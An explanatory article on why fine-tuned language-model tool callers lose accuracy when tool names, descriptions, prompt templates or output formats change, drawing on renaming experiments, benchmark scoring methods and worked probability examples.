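# Brittleness of fine-tuned tool callers to schema, documentation and template changes

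## What a tool caller reads, how it is trained and how it is tested

In tool calling, or function calling, a language model uses outside software. The model produces only text, so to look up a forecast or query a database, it writes a short request in an agreed notation, with the name of a function and the values to pass to it. A separate program reads the request, runs the function and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its answer. Chat assistants use tool calling to search the web, and software agents use it for nearly everything they do.

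Developers often give a model extra training, or fine-tuning, to make it better at writing these requests. On standard tests, a small fine-tuned tool caller can rival much larger general models that lack this training. It can also be brittle, meaning that its accuracy may fall sharply when someone renames a function, rewords its description, adds a similar function beside it or puts the same information in another format, even though the task has not changed. Researchers have offered three explanations: that fine-tuning teaches the wording of an interface rather than what the tools do, that all language models depend on how tools are presented, and that the training data are too narrow. The correct explanation affects what a drop in accuracy can show about memorization.

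### The interface

When a developer passes a Python function to Transformers, a software library that runs many publicly released models, a converter keeps the function's name, the names and types of its arguments, and the explanatory text at its head. Hugging Face's *Tool use* guide explains that the converter ignores the function's code, so the model never receives it. The *tool interface* is everything the model receives about its tools: these names, types and descriptions, and the list of available tools.

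Take an invented tool, `get_weather(city, date)`, which returns the forecast for a city on a given day. A developer would define it like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the weather forecast for a city on a given date.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the city."},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Date as YYYY-MM-DD."}
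    },
    "required": ["city", "date"]
  }
}
```

The *schema* is the structured part, containing the tool's name, its parameters, their types and the required fields. The *tool description*, or documentation, explains in prose what the tool and each parameter do.

These models only continue a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide. The schema and the user's question therefore have to be combined into one sequence. This is done with a *prompt template*, the fixed text and special tokens that wrap tool definitions, messages and calls before the model reads them.

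Qwen's *Key Concepts* page sets out the template for Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. Suppose the user asks, "What will the weather be in Oslo on 14 March 2027?" The text that the model receives begins with a marker that opens the system turn, the part reserved for instructions. Then come a heading, a line permitting the model to call one or more functions, and the schema as JSON between an opening and a closing tag. An instruction about the *output format*, the notation in which the model must write a call, follows: a JSON object inside another pair of tags. A marker closes the system turn, the user's question fills a turn of its own, and a last marker opens the assistant's turn. There the text stops, and the model should continue it, inside the tags, with

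```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "date": "2027-03-14"}}
```

Other model families use quite different templates. In Google's function-calling guide for Gemma 4, the template turns the JSON schema into a compact declaration, with type names in capitals and a special token in place of quotation marks. The model writes a call as the word "call", a colon, the function's name and the arguments in braces. The guide's sample prompts contain no instructions about this notation, so the model must have learned it in training. The guide also includes a few lines of code that find calls by searching for exactly this pattern. If the model wrote a Qwen-style JSON call instead, the search would find nothing and the tool would not run, even if the model had chosen the right tool and arguments.

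Using the right template does not guarantee well-formed calls. Qwen's *Function Calling* guide warns that models sometimes produce malformed ones, and names fine-tuning on one's own data as the ultimate solution.

### Training on tool traces

The usual training material is the *tool trace*, or trajectory, which is a recorded sequence of requests, tool calls and results. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. A strong "teacher" model works through tasks in an environment, developers may filter the recordings, and a second model learns to reproduce what the teacher did.

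Reproduce is meant literally. Software renders each trace through the prompt template into tokens x₁, x₂, … and marks the positions C that the model itself should have written, chiefly the calls. The template affects even this step: the documentation of chat-bricks, a template library, notes that its tool-call templates determine which tokens count towards the loss. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower

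L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over the positions t in C.

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each recorded token, given everything before it. If we treat the tool name `get_weather` as a single token for simplicity, the loss at that token is 0.69 for a model that gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 for a model that gives it 0.99.

A model can get to 0.99 in at least two ways. It can find the listed tool whose description fits the question and copy its name, or it can learn that `get_weather` follows questions about weather. If every weather question in the traces comes with that one name, the loss is the same either way. Gu and colleagues call the first route semantic learning and the second an *interface shortcut*, which covers any call chosen by a familiar name, position or pattern without using the description. They also point out that tests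 often reuse the environment that produced the traces, with the same interface, so the model is tested on names it has already practised.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own calls, a program rewards the ones it marks as correct, and training makes those calls more probable. The calls need not match a recording word for word, but if the tools keep the same names throughout training, the model can get the reward as easily through a shortcut, such as memorizing what each name does, as by reading the descriptions.

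### Scoring a call

The most widely used test is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) built from functions and prompts that experts curated and users contributed. A typical item has a request, one or more function definitions and a reference answer. In an example from NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation* page, similar to the weather tool, the user asks about San Francisco and New York, the model has a `get_weather` function, and the reference contains two calls, one per city.

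BFCL scores most single-turn items by parsing the model's text into an abstract syntax tree, which holds the function's name and each argument separately, and checking the name, the required parameters and the data types. For other items, it runs the call and checks the result. In multi-turn tasks, it checks both the state of a simulated system, such as a virtual filesystem, and the model's responses after every turn, and any failure fails the item, according to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

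Comparison is easy to run and repeat, but whoever writes the checker decides much of what counts as an error. Qwen's guide shows the same 8-billion-parameter model answering the same question through two serving programs, and the location is "San Francisco, California, United States" in one output and "San Francisco, CA, USA" in the other. A literal comparison with a single reference string would fail one of them, while a tolerant weather service would accept both. The same problem arises with notation. The checker in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) accepts Python-style calls, JSON and several other forms, and normalizes key order and numbers before comparing. A stricter parser would report many of those answers as failures.

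One BFCL category offers only unsuitable tools and passes any answer that contains no call, so a model that has stopped producing readable calls may score well on it.

When a tester renames a tool, the reference calls must be updated too. Suppose `get_weather` becomes `fetch_forecast` in the prompt while the reference still contains `get_weather`. A model that reads the new interface and writes `fetch_forecast` then scores zero, while a model that ignores the interface and repeats the old name gets full marks. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) therefore rewrites each reference call to match the renamed schema before scoring. If the calls are executed, the software that runs them must also map the new name to the old function.

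### Eight ways to change the weather tool

Real interfaces do change after deployment, and researchers imitate such changes, or go well beyond them, in tests. Applied to the weather tool, the main ones look like this:

| Change | The weather tool afterwards | Effect on the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | `get_weather` becomes `fetch_forecast` | Preserves meaning |
| Random string | `get_weather` becomes `qx_71b`; the description stays | Removes a clue; the description still identifies the tool |
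| Misleading name | `get_weather` becomes `get_city_news`; the description stays | Misleads |
| Renamed parameter | `city` becomes `location` | Preserves meaning |
| Noisy or outdated description | Advertising copy precedes the useful sentence, or an old example still uses `city` after the field has become `location` | Noise preserves meaning; the old example misleads |
| Added distractor | `get_past_weather(city, date)` joins the list | Preserves meaning if the descriptions tell the two apart |
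| New prompt template | The same schema arrives in Gemma's wrapping and not in Qwen's | Preserves meaning |
| New output format | The model must write `get_weather(city="Oslo", date="2027-03-14")` | Preserves meaning if the prompt specifies the notation; otherwise removes information |

A change is *meaning-preserving* if the same tool still solves the task and a reader can still identify that tool from the interface. Replacing a tool's name with a random string such as `qx_71b` is a borderline case, because it removes a useful hint but leaves the tool identifiable as long as the description is complete. This is why Gu and colleagues keep detailed descriptions when they replace action names with meaningless symbols. If the description were blank, a drop in accuracy would show only that the tool could no longer be identified.

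A *distractor tool* resembles the correct tool but is the wrong choice. Whether it is a fair test depends on how the tools are described. If the description of `get_past_weather` were "Get the weather for a city on a date", two tools would fit the Oslo question, but only one would match the reference.

*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives a realistic example of misleading names, in which two developers happen to choose the same name for different functions. The training data contain a function `fetch_data` that reads user records from a database, and the test contains another `fetch_data` that queries an external service. A model may select the second for a database request because the name is familiar.

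### The accuracy gap

The *accuracy gap* is accuracy on the original interface minus accuracy on the changed one. In an invented example, a fine-tuned caller answers 172 of 200 requests correctly (86%) when `get_weather` and the other tools have their original names. After a tester replaces every name with a synonym, it answers 118 correctly (59%), a gap of 27 percentage points. A general model that goes from 150 correct (75%) to 144 (72%) has a gap of 3 points.

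The gap is a net figure. The invented caller may now fail 60 requests that it used to get right and solve 6 that it used to get wrong. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore also track the requests that a model solved before the change, to separate the harm it caused from errors that were already there. Gu and colleagues define the gap as original minus changed, but their result tables print the average of two changed scores minus the original, so a loss appears there as a negative number.

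### What understanding and recognition would each predict

Suppose one caller understands its tools, in the modest sense that it picks the tool whose description fits the request and writes the call as the current interface specifies, while another only recognizes them. Real models probably do some of both, but the two extremes help explain what each change can reveal.

When `get_weather` is renamed `qx_71b`, the understanding caller writes `qx_71b`, while the recognizing caller guesses or writes `get_weather`, which is no longer on the list. A synonym such as `fetch_forecast` is a gentler test, because a caller that never reads descriptions might still see that the name sounds like weather. When the parameter `city` becomes `location`, the recognizing caller produces a call with a field that the tool does not have. Giving the weather tool the misleading name `get_city_news` should separate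 the two callers most sharply, since recognition would steer a caller away from the correct tool. But a careful human programmer might also hesitate over that name, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks.

Adding a distractor tool is less useful for testing whether a caller reads descriptions. A caller that has learned to write `get_weather` for weather questions will ignore `get_past_weather` and score perfectly, while one that reads descriptions may confuse two that are similar.

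The prediction reverses when the description is outdated. The recognizing caller never uses the description, so it loses no accuracy, whereas the understanding caller may follow the old example and write `city` where the tool now expects `location`. A drop in accuracy after this change is some evidence that the model was using the documentation.

A new prompt template or output format can make either caller fail. A model might use the tool descriptions to match the Oslo question to the right tool, fill in both arguments correctly and then write the call in the notation of its training data. A strict parser would score this call zero, the same as a call to the wrong tool. To tell these failures apart, a tester has to count calls that fail to parse separately from wrong ones.

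## The view that fine-tuning teaches the interface rather than the tool

One explanation for brittle tool callers is that training on tool traces mostly teaches a model to reproduce the names and notation in those traces. In the most direct test, Gu and colleagues renamed the actions in 16 environments and compared agents with and without trace training. The training loss gives a reason to expect such a test to matter.

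### Why training can favour a shortcut

As the weather example showed, a model that reads the tool descriptions and one that relies on an interface shortcut can have the same training loss. More training on the same traces does not separate them, because they differ only when a tool has a new name, and the loss covers only names that occur in the traces.

Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that when five pretrained language models were each fine-tuned 20 times, with only the random seed changing, the resulting models differed in how much they relied on stereotyped associations. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to produce such differences deliberately, by training several models that perform equally well on familiar data but behave differently on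 unfamiliar data.

Equal loss gives no reason to expect either careful reading or a shortcut. A general model can usually read a tool description to some extent before fine-tuning, so equal loss doesn't explain why training would make it worse at handling new names. An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the model scores two names and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Before fine-tuning, `get_weather` scores 3 because its description fits the request, and an unrelated name scores 0. The model writes `get_weather` with probability e³/(e³ + 1) = 0.95. Fine-tuning then adds a habit of writing `get_weather` after weather questions, which raises its score by 4. The probability rises to 0.999, and the loss at that token falls from 0.05 to 0.001.

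Now a tester renames the tool to `fetch_forecast`. The description still gives the new name a score of 3, but habit gives the old name a score of 4, so the model writes the correct name with probability e³/(e³ + e⁴) = 0.27. It reads the description as well as it did before fine-tuning. A large drop in accuracy after renaming can therefore mean that habit has outweighed the model's reading of the description, which is a weaker claim than that the model never understood the tool.

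### Old names, new tasks

Relying on an interface shortcut is different from memorizing the answers to training examples. A model that had only memorized answers would fail on new requests even if every tool kept its name. AgentLM, which Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *AgentTuning*, does not fail in this way. They made it by fine-tuning Meta's openly released Llama 2 models on 1,866 successful or mostly successful traces from six environments, mixed with ordinary conversations.

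One of the environments is WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent is asked for, say, a queen-size bedspread in a certain colour for less than 60 dollars, and it writes `search[keywords]` or `click[value]` until it buys something. The score measures how well the purchase fits the request. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 7.2 on the WebShop test, and AgentLM-13B scored 70.8.

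Zeng and colleagues took their training requests from WebShop's training split and checked them for overlap with the 200 test requests. They counted a run of ten tokens as shared if it had at most four mismatches. Only one test request had more than 80% of its tokens in shared runs. Across the whole test set, 47% of tokens overlapped with the training data, but mostly because the requests repeat stock phrases about price and size. A request for a bedspread may share the words "price lower than 60.00 dollars" with a training request for a T-shirt. AgentLM was therefore solving new requests in an interface it had seen in training.

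### Renaming the actions

PIPE, a test by Gu and colleagues, changes the interface but not the tasks. It covers six environments from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym, two collections of interactive tests for language-model agents. A wrapper program replaces the original action names in everything the agent reads, then translates the new names back before the agent's call reaches the environment. In one version the new names are synonyms, which several reviewers checked for equivalent meaning, and in the other they are the symbols z1, z2 and so on. An agent that uses an original name gets an error message.

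AgentLM-13B, which Gu and colleagues' main table labels "14b", scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols, so its average change Δ is

Δ = (4.44 + 3.08)/2 − 61.2 = −57.44.

This is the largest loss in the study. The synonym version only replaced `search` with `query` and `click` with `select`.

| Model on AgentBench's WebShop | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols | Δ |
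|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 | −53.4 |
| AgentLM-13B | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 | −57.4 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 | −49.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 | −39.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 | −7.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 | −18.5 |

The first four models in the table were trained on AgentBench traces, and the last three are general models from OpenAI. GPT-5-mini also scores near zero when the names are symbols, so a near-zero score in that column is not a sign of trace training. The synonym column separates the groups much better, with the general models scoring between 34 and 56 and the AgentLM models below 5.

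Most losses elsewhere in AgentBench are much smaller. The AgentLM models lost between 5 and 9 points on questions about a knowledge graph, and between 4 and 8 on tasks in a Linux shell. But in the Database environment, where the agent answers questions by writing SQL queries, AgentLM-70B fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and to 13.3 with symbols. The 7B and 13B models lost nothing there, although they were trained on the same traces. If trace training were enough to produce the dependence, the smaller models should have shown it too.

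What counts as an action name also varies between environments. Gu and colleagues renamed the labels "Operation" and "Answer" in the Database environment, and the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which introduce parts of the agent's reply, in AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. These labels are part of the output format rather than names of tools. The symbols also replace ordinary words in the instructions. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the agent originally reads that it can look up its inventory, but in the symbol version it reads that it can look up "the game z2 by z2". Some of the loss under symbols may therefore come from instructions that are harder to follow.

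The general models in the table differ from AgentLM in size, age and training, so their results don't show how Llama 2 would have done with the new names before fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues did not run Llama 2. Its score could hardly have fallen, though, because the Llama 2 chat models scored only 4.4, 7.2 and 1.5 on WebShop with the original names in Zeng and colleagues' tests. After renaming, AgentLM is back at about that level.

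This fits the view that trace training taught AgentLM one notation. Zeng and colleagues found that Llama 2's failures were mostly elementary, such as invalid actions and endless repetition, and that AgentLM made far fewer of them. They concluded that Llama 2 already had the ability to act as an agent and that training had activated it. But if most of the improvement was in writing valid actions in one notation, much of it should disappear when the notation changes. Alternatively, Llama 2 may be a weak base, and a better model with the same training might cope with the change. The results for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 below partly support this second explanation.

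Zeng and colleagues also tested what the traces contribute alone. They scaled each task's score so that the average across models was 1, then averaged the scores over six environments absent from the training data. Llama 2 chat scored 0.38 at 7 billion parameters and 0.49 at 13 billion. At the same sizes, models trained only on traces scored 0.09 and 0.10, and models trained only on conversations scored 0.64 and 0.81. At 70 billion parameters, training only on traces raised the score from 0.51 to 0.87. So for the smaller models, the traces improved performance in the training environments and damaged it elsewhere. But new environments change the tools, the notation and the tasks together, so this damage is equally good evidence that the training data were too narrow.

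Agent-FLAN's training data was designed to separate following a format from reasoning, and Gu and colleagues note that the model often loses less than AgentLM after renaming. In five of the six environments, its mean change is between −1.3 and +2.5. But its original scores in four of those five are 0, 2.5, 6.25 and 8.52, so renaming could not lower them much. In WebShop, where it started at 46.1, it lost 39.3 points. Database is the only environment in which it had a reasonable score (28.3) and kept it.

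Agent-FLAN started from a higher score in an earlier experiment. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) retrained it on Llama 3, a newer base model, and tested it on ALFWorld. They reworded the list of possible actions in five ways, changing the tokens or word order but keeping the meaning. Agent-FLAN's success rate was 67.2% with the original wording and 21.6%, 51.4%, 27.6%, 52.2% and 1.5% with the others, a mean loss of 36 percentage points. A model trained on AgentGym's traces fell from 61.9% to a mean of 31.2%. The 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, which had no such training, went from 22.4% to a mean of 21.2%.

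This is a better control than PIPE has for AgentLM, because the models share a family and a size. It is still inexact, since Fu and colleagues trained most of their models from the base version of Llama 3 and compared them with the instruction-tuned version. Agent-FLAN did worse than the untrained model under two of the five rewordings and better under the other three.

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figures for Agent-FLAN and the AgentGym model, so its table does not replicate the result, but it adds one new system. This system leaves the model that writes the actions unchanged and trains a second model to predict how well an attempt will turn out. The first model makes five attempts, and the second picks one. The training environments included ALFWorld with its ordinary action names. The system completed 54.5% of ALFWorld tasks with the original wording and an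 average of 52% with the five rewordings. Xia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the model that writes the actions may overfit it to the action sequences it has seen and suppress others that would also work. The comparison favours their explanation, although the five attempts may also have made the system more tolerant of mistakes.

### The same models before and after training

For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues did have a proper control, because they fine-tuned two sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on its traces and tested each model before and after. In the table below, "renamed" is the mean of the synonym and symbol scores. SciWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments.

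| Environment | Model | Before, original | Before, renamed | After, original | After, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Gemma3-4B | 7.5 | 6.0 | 30.5 | 7.5 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 22.3 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 50.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.0 |
| SciWorld | Gemma3-4B | 48.3 | 41.8 | 82.2 | 52.1 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 84.7 | 53.8 |
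| | Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 54.6 | 50.8 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| WebShop | Gemma3-4B | 28.3 | 13.8 | 85.8 | 62.8 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 16.0 | 13.2 | 86.5 | 77.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 13.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 9.6 | 9.6 | 88.9 | 82.9 |

The results differ considerably across the three environments. In ALFWorld, the benefit of training disappears when the names change, and three of the four trained models do worse on the new names than before training. Qwen3-8B, for instance, gained 5 points on the original interface and lost 12.5 on the renamed one. This matches the pattern in the invented calculation above, where a habit interferes with reading that used to work.

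In SciWorld, Qwen3-8B gained 26 points on the original interface and 10 on the renamed one. Across the four models, between 30% and 46% of the gain carried over. Gu and colleagues interpret this partial transfer as a mixture of better understanding and shortcuts. That is reasonable, but the gain that carried over could come from learning how the simulated laboratory is laid out, or in what order to do things, rather than from understanding the tools. Such knowledge would help whatever names the interface used.

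The WebShop result is surprising because the AgentLM models collapsed there, whereas here between 85% and 93% of the gain survives renaming. The simulated shop is the same and the synonyms are about equally distant (`find` and `press` instead of `query` and `select`), but the models and their training differ. AgentGym supplies 3,930 WebShop traces and AgentBench only 351, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are much newer than Llama 2. Either difference could be responsible, and nobody has separated them in this comparison. The result does rule out the strong claim that trace training by itself makes a model unable to use its tools when names change.

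If we average Δ over all ten environments, renaming lowers the untrained models' scores by 1 to 3 points and the trained models' by 4 to 11. In most of the remaining seven, training makes little consistent difference. In TextCraft, Gemma3-4B lost 8.5 points both before and after training. In SQLGym, where the agent writes database queries, no trained model lost more than 1.5 points, though all the scores were below 20. The Weather and Movie test sets have only 20 tasks each, so one task is worth 5 points, and Gemma3-4B's 25-point loss on Movie amounts to five tasks.

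In a few environments, training lowered even the score with the original labels. In Maze, where the agent finds its way through a text maze, Qwen3-8B fell from 80 to 16 and Qwen3-14B from 100 to 32. In the word-guessing game Wordle, they fell from 88 to 20 and from 100 to 32. Renaming cannot explain these losses, because the training data used the same labels, and Gu and colleagues offer no other explanation. The losses make the accuracy gap hard to interpret, since a model that already scores low has little room to fall further when the labels change. Gemma3-4B scored 0 on Wordle after training, then 12 and 4 with the new labels, so it appears to benefit from the change.

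### Calls to names that no longer exist

The transcripts show the specific mistakes behind a lower score. In one WebShop task, the prompt listed `find[keywords]` and `press[value]` as the valid actions. A trained agent wrote `click[delft]`, got the reply that `click` was invalid and that it should use `press` instead, and then wrote `click[xx-large]`. In an ALFWorld task, an agent kept writing "go to desk 1" and "go to drawer 1" after receiving an instruction to write "navigate to".

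Gu and colleagues call these legacy calls and count how many occur per task. In SciWorld with synonyms, training raised the number from 0.15 to 13.2 for Gemma3-4B, from 0.05 to 8.3 for Gemma3-12B, from 0.01 to 3.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.03 to 3.9 for Qwen3-14B. With symbols, the trained models made even more, up to 14.3 per task. In ALFWorld with synonyms, the trained models made between 0.3 and 5.5 per task, and the untrained models made almost none.

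The strongest evidence for the interface view is legacy calls, in which a model writes the exact tool name from its training traces even though the prompt lists a different one. A model that was merely confused by unfamiliar names might choose the wrong tool or write a malformed call, but it would have no particular reason to write the trained name. Hammer's test of xLAM, a family of fine-tuned function callers, also suggests reliance on learned names, since xLAM lost accuracy when the test masked the names.

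General training can also leave habits of this kind. In SQLGym, Gu and colleagues changed the label that marks a block of SQL code from "sql" to "query" or to a symbol. Before any trace training, Gemma3-4B still used "sql" 6.9 times per task when the label was "query". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini used it about once per task when the label was a symbol. The "sql" label is common in code online, so these models had presumably seen it many times already.

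For the smaller Gemma model, synonyms were sometimes worse than symbols. After training, Gemma3-4B made 4.0 legacy calls per WebShop task and scored 50.6 with synonyms, compared with 0.09 legacy calls and a score of 75.0 with symbols. Perhaps a related word such as `press` prompts the model to call `click`, while `z2` does not. Renaming with synonyms may be a harsher test than it looks, at least for a model that has learned the original names well.

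Some failures don't involve an old name. In one Database task about Olympic medals, the agent had the new labels "Execute" and "Reply". It used "Reply" correctly, but it answered with the column heading "Total" without running a query, then invented two more user questions and answered them. The new labels may have disrupted the whole learned routine, so that the model skipped a step it had always carried out.

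### Measuring the preference for old names

Counting legacy calls works only if the old names are invalid. Gu and colleagues also wanted to know which name an agent prefers when it can use either. They list each action under its original name and its synonym, tell the agent that the names are equivalent, and count the calls. For task k of K, let n_ori be the number of calls with original names and n_syn the number with synonyms. Interface Reliance is

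IR = exp( (1/K) Σₖ log [ (n_ori⁽ᵏ⁾ + α) / (n_syn⁽ᵏ⁾ + α) ] ).

The constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means no overall preference, and a score of 3 means that the agent uses the original name about three times as often in a typical task. Gu and colleagues run every task twice, reversing the order of the names the second time, to cancel any tendency to pick whichever name comes first.

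Suppose an agent handles three weather tasks and can call either `get_weather`, the name in its training data, or `fetch_forecast`. It makes 7 calls with the old name and none with the new one in task A, 3 and 1 in task B, and 0 and 1 in task C. Adding α = 1 to each count gives ratios of 8/1 = 8, 4/2 = 2 and 1/2 = 0.5. The mean of their logarithms (2.08, 0.69 and −0.69) is 0.69, and exp(0.69) = 2. An ordinary average of the ratios would be 3.5, mainly because of task A. Gu and colleagues chose the logarithm because an agent tends to stick with one name throughout a task, and a few long tasks would otherwise dominate the result.

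The measure agrees with the legacy calls in SciWorld, where training raised it from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B. The highest value is 15.5, for AgentLM-13B in AgentBench's ALFWorld, but it measures reliance on the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" rather than on tool names. Its exact size means little because it depends on α, and the same runs give 29.8 with α = 0.5 and 8.3 with α = 2. Trace training is not the only source of high values. In the Linux environment, GPT-3.5 had a reliance of 2.72 on `bash` over its synonym `exec`, compared with only 1.38 for AgentLM-13B.

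In WebShop, AgentLM-13B has an Interface Reliance of 1.00 and AgentLM-70B has 0.93, which would normally mean that they have no preference for the old names. Yet they lost 57 and 49 points when the old names disappeared. Interface Reliance measures what a model chooses while the familiar names are still in the prompt, whereas Δ measures how its score changes when they are gone. AgentLM may need to see `search` and `click` to recognize the situation and start its learned routine, without being especially inclined to write them.

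A reliance of 1 can also arise without balanced choice. An agent that always uses the first name on the list scores 1 after the order is reversed, and so does an agent that writes no valid calls at all, because (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1. The published tables give the ratios without the underlying counts or the scores from these runs, so they do not show which of these happened in WebShop. Either way, a low Interface Reliance does not mean that an agent will cope with new names.

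### When training produces the dependence

Gu and colleagues suggest that a model that has to learn many functions from limited data will fall back on surface patterns, while a model with few functions and plenty of traces can learn what the functions mean. In AgentGym, SciWorld has 26 functions and ALFWorld has 13, and both show large losses. SQLGym has one function and 3,000 traces, and it shows almost no loss.

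Other environments in the same study do not fit this explanation. In Weather, the trained models made almost no legacy calls, and three of the four had a reliance slightly below 1. The explanation would predict strong shortcuts there, because Weather has 19 functions and only 311 traces, or about 16 traces per function, compared with about 80 in SciWorld. The worst collapse was in AgentBench's WebShop, which has two functions and 351 traces. The number of tools may still matter, but it does not predict which environments will be brittle.

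The length of training also matters. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on AgentLM's traces for eight epochs and tested the model after each. In the Database environment, the original score rose early in training, while the scores with new names fell and Interface Reliance went up. With further training, the scores with new names recovered, the gap narrowed and Interface Reliance fell slightly. A developer who picked the best early checkpoint by its original score would have chosen one more brittle than those before it.

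The recovery was weaker in the Linux environment and appeared mainly with symbols. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that shortcuts are harder to overcome when names are meaningless, but a recovery that appears mainly with meaningless names seems to suggest the opposite.

In SciWorld, Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B for eight epochs without either model really recovering. Both kept a large gap and a high reliance throughout, and Gemma3-4B was the more reliant of the two. The models in the before-and-after comparison were trained for only one epoch, so their losses may overstate what would remain after longer training in an environment like Database, but probably not in SciWorld.

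## The view that all language models depend on how tools are presented

Trace training cannot explain every loss in the renaming experiments, because some general models lost accuracy too. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored almost zero on WebShop when symbols replaced the action names. A second explanation is that every language model chooses a tool by processing the text that presents it, so a change in the text can change the choice whether or not the model was trained on traces. If this explains the whole effect, a fine-tuned caller shares its accuracy gap with the model it came from, and the gap is not evidence of memorization.

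### The name as a clue

Programmers usually name a function after what it does, so a model trained on a lot of code will have learned to treat a tool's name as evidence of its purpose, even if the tool was never in its training data. In the earlier softmax calculation, a fitting description added 3 to a tool's score. If a fitting name adds 2 more, and the list contains `get_weather` and one unrelated tool, the weather tool scores 5 and the other 0, so the model picks the right one with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1) ≈ 0.99.

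If a random string replaces the name, the weather tool keeps the 3 points from its description and the probability is 0.95. If the two tools swap names, the weather tool still has 3 points, but the other tool now has 2 because it is called `get_weather`. The probability falls to e³/(e³ + e²) = 0.73. A synonym such as `fetch_forecast` fits the request about as well as the old name, so it should barely lower the probability.

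This model has no habit left over from traces. It combines two clues, one of which is false after the swap. In the previous section's calculation, the caller with a trained habit fell to 0.27 when only a synonym was used. Testing with synonyms is therefore a better way to tell the two explanations apart than swapping names, because both explanations predict a loss after a swap.

### Names under graded noise

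In an early test, *RoTBench*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) took 105 requests from seven everyday scenarios, with 568 tools in total. They corrupted the names of tools and parameters at four levels of increasing severity but left the tool descriptions unchanged.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | `get_weather(city, date)` |
| Slight | Extra, missing or wrong characters, up to a third of the name | `predict_age` becomes `predOict_aTge` |
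| Medium | The name runs backwards, or a random string replaces it | `get_weather` becomes `rehtaew_teg` |
| Heavy | All tools trade names, or some gain a required parameter with a random name and some parameters trade names | `get_weather` now labels the news tool |
| Union | One kind of noise on tool names and one on parameter names | `rehtaew_teg(cty, date)` |

The slight and medium levels are milder than they look. Half of their test cases corrupt only parameter names, and the other half corrupt the names of only half the tools. The correct tool therefore keeps its name in roughly three out of four cases.

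The score covers the model's first call and has three stages. A model passes tool selection if it names the right tool. It passes parameter identification if it also supplies exactly the right set of parameters, and content filling if every value is right as well. For the Oslo question, a call to `get_weather` with the city but no date would score 1, 0 and 0.

Four of the six models were trained specifically for tool calling. The two versions of ToolLLaMA are Llama 2 models fine-tuned on tool traces covering more than 16,000 functions. The two versions of NexusRaven build on Code Llama and write calls as nested code. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 represented general models, though their broader training probably included some tool calling, since OpenAI offered the feature in both. Three university students answered the same questions from the same documentation. The table shows the percentage of correct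 tool selections.

| | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union | Loss, clean to union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B v1 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 21.9 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B v2 | 70.5 | 65.7 | 59.5 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 26.7 |
| NexusRaven-13B v1 | 55.2 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 44.3 | 42.9 | 12.4 |
| NexusRaven-13B v2 | 73.3 | 76.2 | 72.4 | 62.4 | 56.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 53.3 | 21.9 |
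| GPT-4 | 80.0 | 77.1 | 84.3 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 21.9 |
| Students | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 2.9 |

GPT-4 fell from 80.0 to 58.1, and GPT-3.5 lost just as much. The four models with special tool training lost 19.5 points on average. These results give no evidence that special training made a model more sensitive to names.

The first section raised the doubt that a careful programmer might also hesitate over a misleading name. The students lost less than 3 points, so the descriptions were good enough to identify the tools, and the models failed to make full use of them. GPT-4's scores also follow the order the calculation predicts. It lost nothing at the medium level, where names are mostly meaningless, and 20 points at the heavy level, where half the cases attach a real name to the wrong tool.

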